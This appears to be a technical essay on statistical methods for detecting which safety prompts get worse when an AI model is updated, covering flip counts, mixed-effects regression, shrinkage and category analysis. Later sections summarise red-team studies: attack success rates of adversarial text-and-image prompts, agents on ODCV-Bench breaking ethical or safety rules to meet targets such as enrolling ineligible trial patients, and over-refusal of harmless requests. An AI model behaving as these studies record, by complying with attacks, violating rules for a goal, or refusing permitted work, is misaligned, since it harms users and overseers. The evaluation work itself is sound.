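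If that reading is right, an update can pass the check only if it worsens clearly more items than it improves. An update with 254 real worsenings and 306 real improvements would fail. Qwen's failed check is therefore weak evidence that its worsenings were noise.

The Llama result is unreliable for a different reason, because its counts and its limit don't match. The counts of 321 and 270 come from the larger tally, but the limit of 229 fits the smaller one, where an even split of 426 changed items gives a limit of about 230. If either tally were used throughout, Llama's worsenings would also fail the test. A better check would be to mix individual answers from the two models, as Zhong and colleagues did with their trained models, because this shows how large the changes would be by chance.

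### One error value for every item

The index also uses one error value for all items in a pair, although some items vary much more than others. More than half of the exam questions got the same result every time from both models, which lowers the average error.

For an item that both Llama models get right half the time, the standard error of the difference is 22 points, not 8.5. The index would flag this item whenever the two scores differ by at least two answers in ten, which happens by chance about half the time.

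| Pass probability under both models | Chance that the index flags a change | Chance that it flags a worsening |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 24% | 12% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Cacioli defends the single error value with a second analysis, planned in advance, that used separate values for items of different difficulty. It flagged even more changes as reliable, so he considers the main analysis conservative. But a larger total doesn't show that the original flags were correct. Separate values lower the error for items the models nearly always get right or wrong, so smaller changes on those items can count as reliable, and the total can rise even if many flags on the 50% items are noise.

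He also compared the index with single answers at temperature zero for the Llama pair. Of the 425 items that the index classed as changed, 179 (42%) showed no change in the single answers. Of the 329 items that flipped in the single answers, 83 (25%) had no reliable change on the index. The abstract gives this 25% as a share of unchanged items, but it is a share of flipped items. Only about 5% of unchanged items flipped. The two methods often disagree, but the comparison can't establish which is right, because the index also makes errors and the temperatures differed.

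Cacioli names a beta-binomial model as a way to handle unequal errors. This model gives each prompt its own pass probability and describes how those probabilities vary across the set. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a beta-binomial model fit results from a test of AI agents better than a binomial model did. For a simple list of worsened prompts, Fisher's test also avoids the problem, because it uses only each prompt's own answers.

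### Regression toward the mean

Developers often look especially closely at prompts that the old model failed. Some of those failures were due to chance, so scores on these prompts will tend to improve the next time, even if the same model answers them. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean.

In the running example, the new model passed 60 of the 100 prompts that the old model failed, an apparent improvement from 0% to 60%. But the old model would pass about 30 of those 100 on a second try. Its two runs gave different results on 6% of the full prompt set, which is also 60 prompts, and about half of these failed first and passed second.

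| Old model's first grade | Prompts | Old model, first run | Old model, second run | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 900 | 100% | 96.7% | 95.6% |
| Fail | 100 | 0% | 30% | 60% |

The real improvement on the failed prompts is therefore about 30 points, from 30% to 60%. The same effect exaggerates losses among the prompts that passed. The new model scores 4.4 points lower on them than the old model did, but the old model would also score 3.3 points lower on a second run.

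The remedy is to choose the prompts first, then rerun the old model on them and compare the new model with that second run. This matters most for test sets built from past failures. If a team collects 200 successful attacks on its old model and finds that the new one resists 40% of them, it can't tell how much of that 40% is improvement without knowing how many the old model would resist on another try.

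Cacioli found that among the remaining Llama items that the old model got right at most 20% of the time, 163 improved and none worsened. Among those it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 worsened and none improved. He attributes this partly to regression toward the middle of the range. The limits of the scale also contribute, because an item at 0% can't fall and one at 100% can't rise. An analyst with ten old answers per item can remove the selection effect by using five to sort the items by difficulty and the other five to measure the change.

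### Failures too rare to see

Ten answers to a prompt provide little evidence about rare failures. A model with a 5% chance of failing on each answer will still pass all ten about 60% of the time.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give an exact limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. With 95% confidence and n patients, it is

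highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The same formula works for n independent answers without a failure:

| Clean answers | Highest failure rate compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

When no failures are observed, a common shortcut for the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is to divide 3 by the number of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications, but only for more than 30 cases. For ten answers, the shortcut gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

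*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to AI safety tests and shows that a clean result is less useful for judging an improvement. Suppose someone thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. After 520 clean answers, their confidence in the lower rate should rise from 50% to only about 56%.

Comparing two models' failure rates on one prompt takes more answers than setting a limit on one model's rate. If the old model never fails and each model gives ten answers, the new model must fail at least four times for the one-sided p-value to fall below 0.05. With 16 or more answers each, it must fail at least five times. If the new model's true failure rate is 1%, an 80% chance of seeing at least five failures would require about 670 answers from each model, or 1.34 million answers in total for 1,000 prompts.

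Some failures are too rare to measure even by repeating a prompt many times. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that produces an unsafe answer one time in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes importance sampling as an alternative. The tester alters the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. If the altered model gives a particular answer 1,000 times as often, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. The estimate depends on the altered model producing the same kinds of harmful answer as the original, which the paper identifies as the main difficulty.

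In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each request's probability of producing a harmful behavior. They use how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests to predict failures across a whole stream of requests, at up to 1,000 times the tested volume. Applying this method to both models could reveal a growing risk in future use, but it wouldn't identify which prompts in an existing set had worsened.

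### Screening first, then confirming

In a two-stage test, the developer collects most of the extra answers on prompts that seem to have gotten worse. In the first stage, both models answer every prompt ten times, and the developer selects the prompts that the new model passes at least two fewer times than the old one. In the second stage, both models answer only those prompts, perhaps 50 times each, and the developer applies Fisher's test with the Benjamini-Hochberg method to the second-stage answers alone.

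The developer must leave the first-stage answers out of that test. A prompt on which performance hasn't changed may be on the list because the new model happened to do badly on it in the first stage, and including those answers would count that chance result as evidence of a real decline.

Take an invented set of 1,000 prompts in which 50 have fallen from 95% to 60% and the rest are unchanged:

| Prompts | Pass probability, old to new | Expected number selected |
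|---|---|---|
| 800 | 99% to 99% | 3 |
| 100 | 90% to 90% | 12 |
| 50 | 50% to 50% | 13 |
| 50 | 95% to 60% | 44 |

The first stage selects about 72 prompts, of which 28 are false alarms. With 50 fresh answers from each model and a 10% limit on false discoveries, the second stage should confirm nearly all 44 real declines and only about one of the false alarms. The whole test takes about 27,200 answers, compared with 100,000 if every prompt were given 50 answers from each model.

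The screen often misses small losses. It has only a 9% chance of selecting a prompt that falls from 100% to 95%. The developer can estimate how much the screen misses by adding a random sample of unselected prompts to the second stage. The most dangerous requests should go to the second stage whatever their first results, since even a small loss on them matters.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* gives little reason to rely on the model's own confidence to screen for prompts that got worse, although doing so would take less work. The new model's confidence best predicted worsening on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while differences between the two models' probabilities worked better on harder mathematics and programming. A safety team can't infer from these results which signal would work on harmful requests.

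*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible way to divide one model's answers among prompts. After each answer, the method updates the estimated pass probability for that prompt, then picks the prompt whose next answer should help most in estimating how many prompts exceed a chosen pass probability. On two tests of AI agents, it needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than giving every prompt the same number. It helped little on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them. Finding prompts that got worse would require a version that targets the difference between two models.

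*SafeStart* (2026) is a good example of confirmation in a related setting, where a service saves computing power by using fewer of a model's internal components for each request. It first reruns the original model with the prompts in a different order to see how many safety labels change without any modification, and counts a modified model as having excess changes only if more labels change than in a rerun. After finalizing all the settings and the main tests, it repeats the comparison on 889 requests that do not closely resemble any in the earlier sets. New requests test whether an overall decline extends beyond the original set, but to confirm that a particular prompt got worse, the developer needs fresh answers to that prompt.

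Repeated sampling can't correct a grader that makes the same mistake every time, so someone should read the failing answers to each prompt confirmed to have got worse. Zhong and colleagues did a similar check on items that BERT-Mini almost always got right and BERT-Large almost always got wrong. They mixed these with ordinary items and judged the official answers without knowing which were which. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, they judged the official answer clearly correct for 66% of the worsened items and 86% of the others. Some of the apparent declines were therefore faults in the test, but many were real, and they found no obvious pattern in those.

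## How a regression model can hide worsened prompts

Fisher's test uses the answers to one prompt at a time. A regression model fits all the prompts together, which makes better use of a small number of answers and lets the analyst adjust for categories or reasoning settings. The usual version has a single coefficient for the new model, so if that coefficient is positive, the regression estimates an improvement on every prompt, even if many got worse.

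### One coefficient for every prompt

Logistic regression, the standard kind for pass-or-fail grades, works with odds. The odds of a pass are the pass probability divided by the failure probability, so a prompt with a 90% pass probability has odds of 9. The regression predicts the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. These can take any value, so the analyst can add effects together without getting a probability below 0% or above 100%. For two models that answer the same prompts, the formula is

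log-odds of a pass = baseline of the prompt + coefficient × new

where "new" is 0 for the old model's answers and 1 for the new model's. The baseline allows some prompts to be harder than others. Estimating 1,000 separate baselines from two answers each distorts the result, and in the running example it would double the coefficient. Analysts usually assume instead that the baselines follow a normal distribution across prompts, and estimate only its mean and standard deviation. Statisticians call a baseline of this kind a random intercept.

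Suppose the coefficient is 0.405. Adding 0.405 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 1.5, with these results:

| Pass probability, old model | Pass probability, new model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | +4.3 points |
| 50% | 60.0% | +10.0 points |
| 90% | 93.1% | +3.1 points |
| 99% | 99.3% | +0.3 points |

The estimated gains differ in size, but all are positive, whatever the prompt's baseline. A developer who reports a positive coefficient from this regression has assumed that no prompt got worse.

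The running example gives exactly this coefficient. Dividing a prompt's chance of a positive flip by its chance of a negative flip gives

(1 − p)q ÷ p(1 − q) = [q ÷ (1 − q)] ÷ [p ÷ (1 − p)]

The right side is the odds ratio, the new odds divided by the old odds. The regression assumes this ratio is the same for every prompt, so it should also be the ratio of positive to negative flips across the whole set. The estimate is therefore 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, with a 95% interval from just above 1 to about 2.2. The 900 prompts with matching grades don't affect the estimate.

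Under the regression model, all 40 negative flips are due to chance. That is correct if 200 weak prompts improved slightly, but badly wrong if 800 prompts worsened slightly and 100 improved greatly. Both patterns produce the same four counts on average, so the coefficient is about 0.405 in either case.

### Two odds ratios for the same update

A developer can also calculate an odds ratio from the overall pass rates. The odds are 920 to 80 for the new model and 900 to 100 for the old one, which gives

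(920 ÷ 80) ÷ (900 ÷ 100) = 11.5 ÷ 9 = 1.28

The odds ratios 1.28 and 1.5 are both correct, but they come from different kinds of regression. Huang's *STAT 226 Lecture 26*, from a University of Chicago course, calls these "population-averaged" and "subject-specific". The subjects in a safety evaluation are prompts, so 1.28 is the population-average odds ratio and 1.5 is the prompt-specific one.

The pattern with 200 weak prompts shows why they differ. Each weak prompt's pass probability rises from 50% to 60%, so its odds of passing rise from 1 to 1.5. The other 800 prompts always pass under both models. The average pass probability over all 1,000 prompts therefore rises from 90% to 92%, which is an odds ratio of 1.28. This is smaller than the 1.5 for each prompt that changed because the prompts that always pass raise both averages and leave less room for change.

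The same thing happens whenever baselines vary and the coefficient isn't zero. Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988), in *Models for Longitudinal Data*, give a simple approximation for normally distributed baselines. If s is the standard deviation of the baselines in log-odds, then

population-average coefficient ≈ prompt-specific coefficient ÷ √(1 + 0.346 × s²)

In the running example, a random-intercept regression reproduces the four counts when s is about 2.7. The formula then gives a population-average odds ratio of 1.24, while the true figure is 1.28, so the formula is only a rough approximation when pass rates are this high.

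The population-average odds ratio measures how the odds of a pass changed for a prompt drawn at random from the set. Calculating it requires only the two totals, with no assumption that the prompts all changed in the same way. But it depends on the mix of prompts. Adding 1,000 prompts that both models always pass would change it from 1.28 to 1.26, even if neither model changed.

The prompt-specific odds ratio measures how the odds changed for a given prompt, but it describes individual prompts only if they all changed by the same factor. In the pattern with 800 worsened prompts, no prompt in the set has an odds ratio of 1.5.

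Neither number is a probability or a count of prompts. An odds ratio of 1.5 doesn't mean that prompts are 50% more likely to pass, and finding 1.5 in one report and 1.28 in another doesn't show that the first update was better.

### Letting the effect vary by prompt

An analyst can replace the single coefficient with a separate one for each prompt:

log-odds of a pass = baseline of the prompt + slope of the prompt × new

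The analyst treats the slopes as draws from a distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates its mean and standard deviation. Slopes treated this way are called random slopes. A prompt has worsened if its slope is below zero.

Suppose the slopes are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. About 31% of them are then below zero. The regression with random slopes would therefore estimate that nearly a third of the prompts got worse, while the regression with one coefficient would show an improvement.

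The average pass rate also depends on how much the slopes vary. In the table below, every prompt starts with a 90% pass probability and the mean slope is always 0.5.

| Standard deviation of the slopes | Worsened prompts | New average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 93.7% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 31% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 40% | 84.5% |

In the last row, the mean slope is still positive, but the pass rate falls by 5.5 points. A prompt that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points but lose up to 90, so large negative slopes change the pass rate more than large positive ones. Before reporting an improvement, the developer should convert the fitted slopes back into pass probabilities and average those.

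A prompt's baseline and slope may also be related. Prompts that the old model nearly always passed have little room to improve, and an update that loosens refusals could affect them most. *Adventures in Covariance*, a set of notes on Richard McElreath's statistics textbook, describes the conventional way to model such a relationship, which is to draw each baseline and slope together from a two-dimensional normal distribution. The regression can then estimate whether prompts with high baselines tend to have lower slopes.

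### Why one answer per model is not enough

Estimating random slopes requires repeated answers to each prompt. With one answer from each model, the data consist of four counts that add up to 1,000, so only three are free to vary. The regression without random slopes already estimates three quantities (the mean and standard deviation of the baselines, and the coefficient) and reproduces all four counts exactly. The counts therefore provide no further information for estimating how much the slopes vary.

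Slopes that vary across prompts, with a mean of about 0.63 and a standard deviation of 1, can produce the same counts of 860, 40, 60 and 40, given suitable baselines. About a quarter of the prompts would then have worsened, compared with none under the single coefficient. We cannot tell from the counts which answer is correct.

*Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests* (Nestler and Salditt, 2024) describes a regression for psychology trials in which the slope varies from person to person, even though each person has only one score. This works because a treatment that helps some people more than others makes the treated group's scores more spread out. The variance of single pass-or-fail grades doesn't reveal such differences, because it depends only on the pass rate. A 92% pass rate always gives a variance of 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736, however many prompts got worse.

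The software may still print an estimate. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a related problem with random intercepts. In simulated pass-or-fail data with weakly related questions, the software estimated both variances as exactly zero, although the simulation included real variation. A developer who gets a slope variance of zero should check whether the data could have revealed a larger one.

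### What a normal distribution of slopes implies

A normal distribution extends without limit in both directions. Unless the standard deviation is zero, some slopes must be negative, so the regression will always estimate that at least a few prompts worsened.

Suppose half of the prompts have a slope of 0.2 and the other half a slope of 1.4, so every prompt improved. The slopes have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, but a normal distribution with those values puts about 9% of slopes below zero.

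Assuming that slopes are normally distributed can also make a few severe losses look like many mild ones. Suppose 98% of the prompts have a slope of 0.5 and 2% have a slope of −4, which would lower a pass probability from 90% to 14%. The mean slope is 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.63. A normal distribution with those values implies that 26% of the prompts worsened and that a slope of −4 or lower is practically impossible. A safety team that relied on this model would expect mild losses on about 260 of 1,000 prompts, when the update had caused severe losses on 20.

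In *Adventures in Covariance*, the only alternative McElreath names is Student's t distribution. It allows more extreme slopes than the normal distribution, so it would fit the 20 broken prompts better. But it still extends in both directions, so it too would imply that some prompts worsened in a set where every prompt improved.

### Estimates pulled toward the mean

The regression combines each prompt's own answers with the pattern across the whole set, so a prompt with few answers gets an estimate close to the average. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents AISI's statistical framework for evaluations, calls this "shrinkage" and describes it as useful because it makes estimates more stable.

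Take a prompt that the old model passes nine times in ten and the new model seven times in ten. Its own answers give a slope of −1.35, with a standard error of 1.26. If the slopes across the set have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the combined estimate is roughly −0.2. For a prompt that falls from nine passes to eight, the combined estimate is about zero. (These figures treat the estimation error as normal, which is only approximate with ten answers.)

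The adjustment is reasonable on average, because a prompt often loses one or two passes in ten by chance. But it is risky for a prompt that differs from the others. If the new AI model really has become less safe on a request about nerve agents, improvements on hundreds of requests about insults will pull the estimate for that request upward. Grouping similar prompts reduces this problem, and collecting extra answers to the most dangerous prompts reduces it further.

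Shrinkage also makes the estimated slopes less spread out than the real ones. If every prompt's own estimate had a standard error of 1.26, only about 21% of the combined estimates would be negative, even though 31% of the prompts had worsened. Counting the negative estimates would understate the number of worsened prompts by about a third. The developer should instead calculate each prompt's probability of having worsened and average those probabilities. For example, a prompt with an estimate of −0.2 has about a 60% chance of having worsened.

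### Checking the regression

A simple first check is to compare the regression with and without random slopes. Luettgau and colleagues make this kind of comparison with the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well each regression would predict new data, with a penalty for flexibility. If random slopes clearly improve the predictions, a single coefficient is too simple.

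A result is harder to interpret when adding random slopes doesn't improve the regression. Nestler and Salditt simulated trials to see how often various tests detected a treatment effect that differed between people. In small and moderate samples, all the tests usually missed even substantial differences. Their trials gave each person only one treatment, so a developer with ten answers per prompt from both models is much better able to detect differences. Even so, the comparison can favor a regression without random slopes simply because there are too few answers.

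A second check asks whether any slopes are negative. The psychologists Julia Haaf and Jeffrey Rouder developed models in 2017 for asking whether everyone shows an effect in the same direction. One of their subjects was the Stroop task, in which people take longer to name the color of a word's ink if the word spells a different color. They found that everyone is slowed down, by varying amounts. The equivalent for an update would be to compare four regressions:

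- No prompt changes.
- Every prompt improves by the same amount in log-odds.
- Every prompt improves, by differing amounts.
- Prompts change by differing amounts in either direction.

The third regression is the important addition because it allows the effect to vary without implying that any prompts got worse. The analyst compares the regressions using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favor of the fourth over the third means that the observed results are ten times as probable under the fourth, which is fairly strong evidence that some prompts got worse.

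The comparison depends on what the analyst assumed beforehand about the likely size of the slopes. *A note on the normality assumption for Bayesian models of constraint* reports that critics commonly object to the assumption of normally distributed data in Haaf and Rouder's models. Pass-or-fail grades, such as counts of passes out of ten, need a binomial version of the model. Safety sets also contain many prompts that pass every time under both AI models, so the analyst should allow for a group of prompts with no change.

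*Does Every Study?* applies the same method to meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. It argues that researchers should first ask whether every study agrees, because the average may be uninterpretable if studies find effects in opposite directions. That view of the average is too strong for a safety evaluation, where the average change remains useful even when some prompts get worse. But it is still sensible to check first whether all prompts moved in the same direction, because a coefficient shared by all of them means little without that check.

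The most direct check is to simulate results from the fitted regression and compare them with real ones. In the running example, the regression with one coefficient matches the single-run table perfectly. It also makes predictions about a second run of each model, which the developer can compare with the results of the two runs:

| | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's self-disagreement | 10.7% | 6% |
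| New model's self-disagreement | 9.0% | 5% |
| Passed twice under the old model, failed twice under the new | 5 prompts | 18 prompts |
| Failed twice under the old model, passed twice under the new | 11 prompts | 32 prompts |

The regression's predictions are far off. With only a small shift shared by all prompts, it can explain why the two models' answers differ on 10% of the prompts only if each model's own answers to the same prompt differ about as often. Each model's answers are more consistent than that, and many more prompts reversed completely than the regression predicts. Refitting it to all four answers would change the estimates, but no single small shift could explain why answers differ less often within each model than between the two.

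### What current evaluation methods allow

In a paper published in August 2026, Mandujano Reyes extends Miller's paired comparison to more than two models. The regression represents each score as the sum of an overall mean, the language model's effect, the question's effect and random error. The paper compares six open-weight models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, which gives 15 pairs. Five pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple tests, and three still did after it.

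The regression needs an effect for each question. An earlier version included only an effect for each subject area, and the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 from an ordinary paired test.

This method doesn't let the difference between two models vary by question. If one model is unusually weak on a particular question, the method counts that weakness as random error, along with ordinary sampling noise. However, because the method works with scores instead of log-odds, the estimated difference in a complete paired test is the average change, which remains correct even if scores on some questions fell. Mandujano Reyes recommends checking pass-or-fail results with a logistic regression or a rank-based test. A logistic regression with the same structure would add the assumption that every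 question shifts by the same amount in log-odds.

Luettgau and colleagues go further in an example that compares GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. Each language model has its own effect for each benchmark, so one could be better at coding and the other at reasoning. GPT-4o did better on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, with an estimated pass rate of 47% to 53%, against 34% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its lead on BoolQ, a reading benchmark, was smaller. But for a given model, the regression assigns every question in a benchmark the same pass probability. It could show that a new model had got worse on the self-harm category overall, but it would miss individual prompts that had got worse in a category whose average had risen.

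The example with AI agents comes closest to letting the difference between models vary by item. Four language models attempted up to 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, usually ten times per task at each reasoning setting. The regression has an effect for each model and one for each task. In the beta-binomial version, the pass probability for each combination of model, task and reasoning setting can differ from what those effects predict, so one model can be better than another overall but worse on some tasks.

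The beta-binomial version fit better, which suggests that shared effects could not fully explain the results. However, the extra variation includes tasks' unusual responses to more reasoning as well as differences between models. Luettgau and colleagues used the regression to study reasoning effort and did not estimate how many tasks one model handled worse than another.

| Method | Does the baseline vary by prompt? | Does the difference between models vary? |
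|---|---|---|
| Mandujano Reyes | Yes | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues, four benchmarks | No | By benchmark |
| Luettgau and colleagues, agent tasks | Yes | By task, mixed with other variation |

The HiBayES software has no ready-made regression with random slopes for prompts. Its *Statistical Models* page lists regressions for nested groups and one with optional interactions, which let one effect depend on another. *Getting Started* shows how to compare a regression that has separate effects for model and capability with one that also includes their interaction. A developer could use such an interaction to let the effect of an update differ between categories. Treating each of 1,000 prompts as its own category would mean estimating 1,000 effects independently, and most would be very uncertain with only ten answers per model to each prompt.

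The software accepts custom regressions but is still in development, according to its documentation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), which uses the same software, reports that hierarchical regressions of any kind "remain largely absent from AI evaluation practice".

A custom regression for an update needs a baseline and a slope for each prompt, and its data are the number of passes out of ten from each model. HiBayES fits a regression by drawing thousands of sets of plausible values for all its quantities. From each set, the developer can calculate p and q for every prompt and count the prompts where q is lower than p. The middle 95% of those counts gives a range for the number of worsened prompts, which a single coefficient cannot provide. The developer should then repeat the calculation with a different distribution of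 slopes, because this choice can change the range even with the same answers.

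## Finding where the worsened prompts lie and how serious they are

A count of worsened prompts gives the same weight to a rude joke and to instructions for making a nerve agent. To decide what to fix, a developer also needs to know which subjects, languages and kinds of input the worsened prompts involve, and how harmful the new responses are. Dividing the prompts into these categories leaves fewer in each group, which makes a real decline harder to tell from chance.

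### Categories fixed in advance

Suppose the 1,000 harmful requests in the running example fall into five categories:

| Category | Prompts | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 400 | 10 | 34 | +6.0 |
| Hate | 300 | 10 | 16 | +2.0 |
| Illegal drugs | 200 | 10 | 8 | −1.0 |
| Self-harm | 80 | 7 | 1 | −7.5 |
| Weapons | 20 | 3 | 1 | −10.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 60 | +2.0 |

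The overall gain comes from the two largest categories. If each category counted equally, the average would fall by 2.1 points, so whether it rises or falls depends on how many prompts the developer happened to write for each category.

The developer should define the categories before seeing the results. Anyone who sorts 100 flips by enough features (topic, length, tone, language) will eventually find a group in which most flips are negative. Correcting for multiple tests only works if the analyst knows how many groups they tried.

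Choosing a category because it looks bad also tends to exaggerate its decline. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, to see whether their behavior changed on unrelated questions. In a preliminary run on seven dimensions of behavior, training on harmful advice changed the overall score by only −2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4). But the score for self-interest, which measures how often the model turns down resources or access it doesn't need, fell by about 18 points.

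Kaplan then wrote new questions on self-interest and repeated the test. The fall was 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. He had expected a somewhat smaller fall this time, because he had chosen that dimension for its large effect. A developer who finds an unexpected weak spot can likewise confirm it on new prompts.

### Small categories and partial pooling

The 10-point decline on weapons comes from three negative flips and one positive flip, and its standard error is 9.7 points. Partial pooling pulls such an uncertain figure toward the average, as a regression with random slopes does for individual prompts:

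pooled estimate = w × the category's own change + (1 − w) × the average across categories

w = variance between categories ÷ (variance between categories + the category's squared standard error)

The "variance between categories" describes how much the true changes differ from one category to another. A standard estimate from the table puts their standard deviation at about 4.2 points and their average at about zero. (The average is below 2 because this method gives the categories more equal weight.)

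| Category | Own change | Standard error | Weight on own change | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | +6.0 | 1.6 | 0.87 | +5.2 |
| Hate | +2.0 | 1.7 | 0.86 | +1.7 |
| Illegal drugs | −1.0 | 2.1 | 0.80 | −0.8 |
| Self-harm | −7.5 | 3.4 | 0.60 | −4.5 |
| Weapons | −10.0 | 9.7 | 0.16 | −1.6 |

After pooling, self-harm is the most worrying category, with about a 95% chance of a real decline. The weapons estimate is now close to zero, but only because it comes mostly from the other categories' data. The 95% range for weapons still runs from about −9 to +6 points, and even that is too narrow, because five categories give only a rough estimate of how much true changes vary between categories. Writing more weapons prompts would reduce this uncertainty. At the same flip rates, about 150 would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point decline.

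### Harmful and harmless prompts

A model that simply refuses more often will score better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones. Suppose the developer adds 1,000 harmless requests to the running example:

| | Old model passes | New model passes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful requests | 900 | 920 | +2 points |
| 1,000 harmless requests | 970 | 950 | −2 points |
| All 2,000 | 1,870 | 1,870 | 0 points |

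The pooled pass rate is 93.5% for both models, even though the new one is more cautious. If the test had included only 200 harmless requests, with the same pass rates for each type of request, the pooled score would have risen from 91.2% to 92.5%. A developer could therefore make the new model look better just by testing fewer harmless requests. Reporting separate pass rates and flip counts avoids this problem.

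Harmless requests are more likely to reveal changes in caution if they superficially resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Few models refuse to explain how to bake bread, so a set of requests like that would miss most changes.

A model can fail on a harmless prompt by giving a harmful response as well as by refusing needlessly. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, a Microsoft study, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) ran six models on the same 600 public prompts and had a language model grade both the prompts and the responses for harm. The share of harmful responses changed little overall, from 11.5% for GPT-4.1 to 11.0% for GPT-5, but it fell from 17.2% to 14.0% on prompts the grader rated harmful and rose from 6.3% to 8.3% on prompts it rated safe.

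Those percentages amount to about nine fewer harmful responses to harmful prompts and six more harmful responses to safe ones, differences that could easily be chance. The grader was also unreliable, as human annotators agreed with only 23% of its harmful labels on a separate set of responses. Some of the responses to safe prompts that it labeled harmful were ordinary historical or educational answers that mentioned violence.

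### Text, images and languages

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, compared older and newer models from four families, all of which accept images as well as text. Professional testers wrote 726 adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out harmful responses. Half used only text, and the other half made the same requests by combining text with an image. Both generations received all the prompts, and people rated the responses.

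The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful response, so lower is better:

| Update | All prompts | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% to 27% | 30% to 26% | 9% to 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% to 19% | 12% to 20% | 5% to 19% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62% to 55% | 63% to 60% | 61% to 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39% to 34% | 31% to 33% | 47% to 35% |

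For the GPT models, attack success rose by 8 points overall, falling by 4 on text prompts but rising by 18 on prompts with images. For the Qwen models, it rose by 2 points on text prompts and fell by 12 on prompts with images. On text prompts alone, GPT would have appeared to improve and Qwen to worsen slightly, the opposite of their overall results.

One passage of the paper gives much lower attack success rates for GPT-4o than the table does, 4.3% on text and 6.7% with images. By those figures, success on text prompts would have risen by 22 points instead of falling by 4. The table is probably correct, because the published counts of individual ratings support its overall rate of 19%.

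The matched prompts allow a direct comparison of the two changes, which differ by 22 points for GPT (+18 against −4). Testing text and images separately and noting that only one change is significant is weaker, because two groups can have almost the same change and still fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

The same approach works for languages. The developer translates each request, calculates the change in each language and compares the changes. When calculating the standard error, the developer should treat all translations of a request as one group.

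Splitting prompts by several features at once can leave too few in each group to analyze. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with earlier models covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. With 1,000 prompts, each combination would have only about nine on average. It is usually better to examine policy areas and languages separately, and to examine combinations only in a few cases where the developer has a specific concern.

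### The same tasks under successive AI agents

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target only by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, an agent must invite 50 patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 are eligible. Each scenario has two versions, one that requires the agent to reach the target and one that only encourages it to.

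A panel of language models scored each run from 0 to 5 for severity, and a median score of 3 or more counted as a violation. Older and newer models from nine families faced the same scenarios:

| Update | Violation rate | Change in points (95% interval) | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% to 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) | 1.56 to 2.56 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% to 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) | 0.39 to 0.71 |
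| Qwen 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% to 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) | 1.76 to 1.67 |
| Kimi K2-0905 to K2.6 | 32.5% to 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) | 1.47 to 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% to 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) | 0.07 to 0.01 |
| GLM 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% to 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) | 1.96 to 0.92 |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% to 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) | 1.68 to 1.37 |
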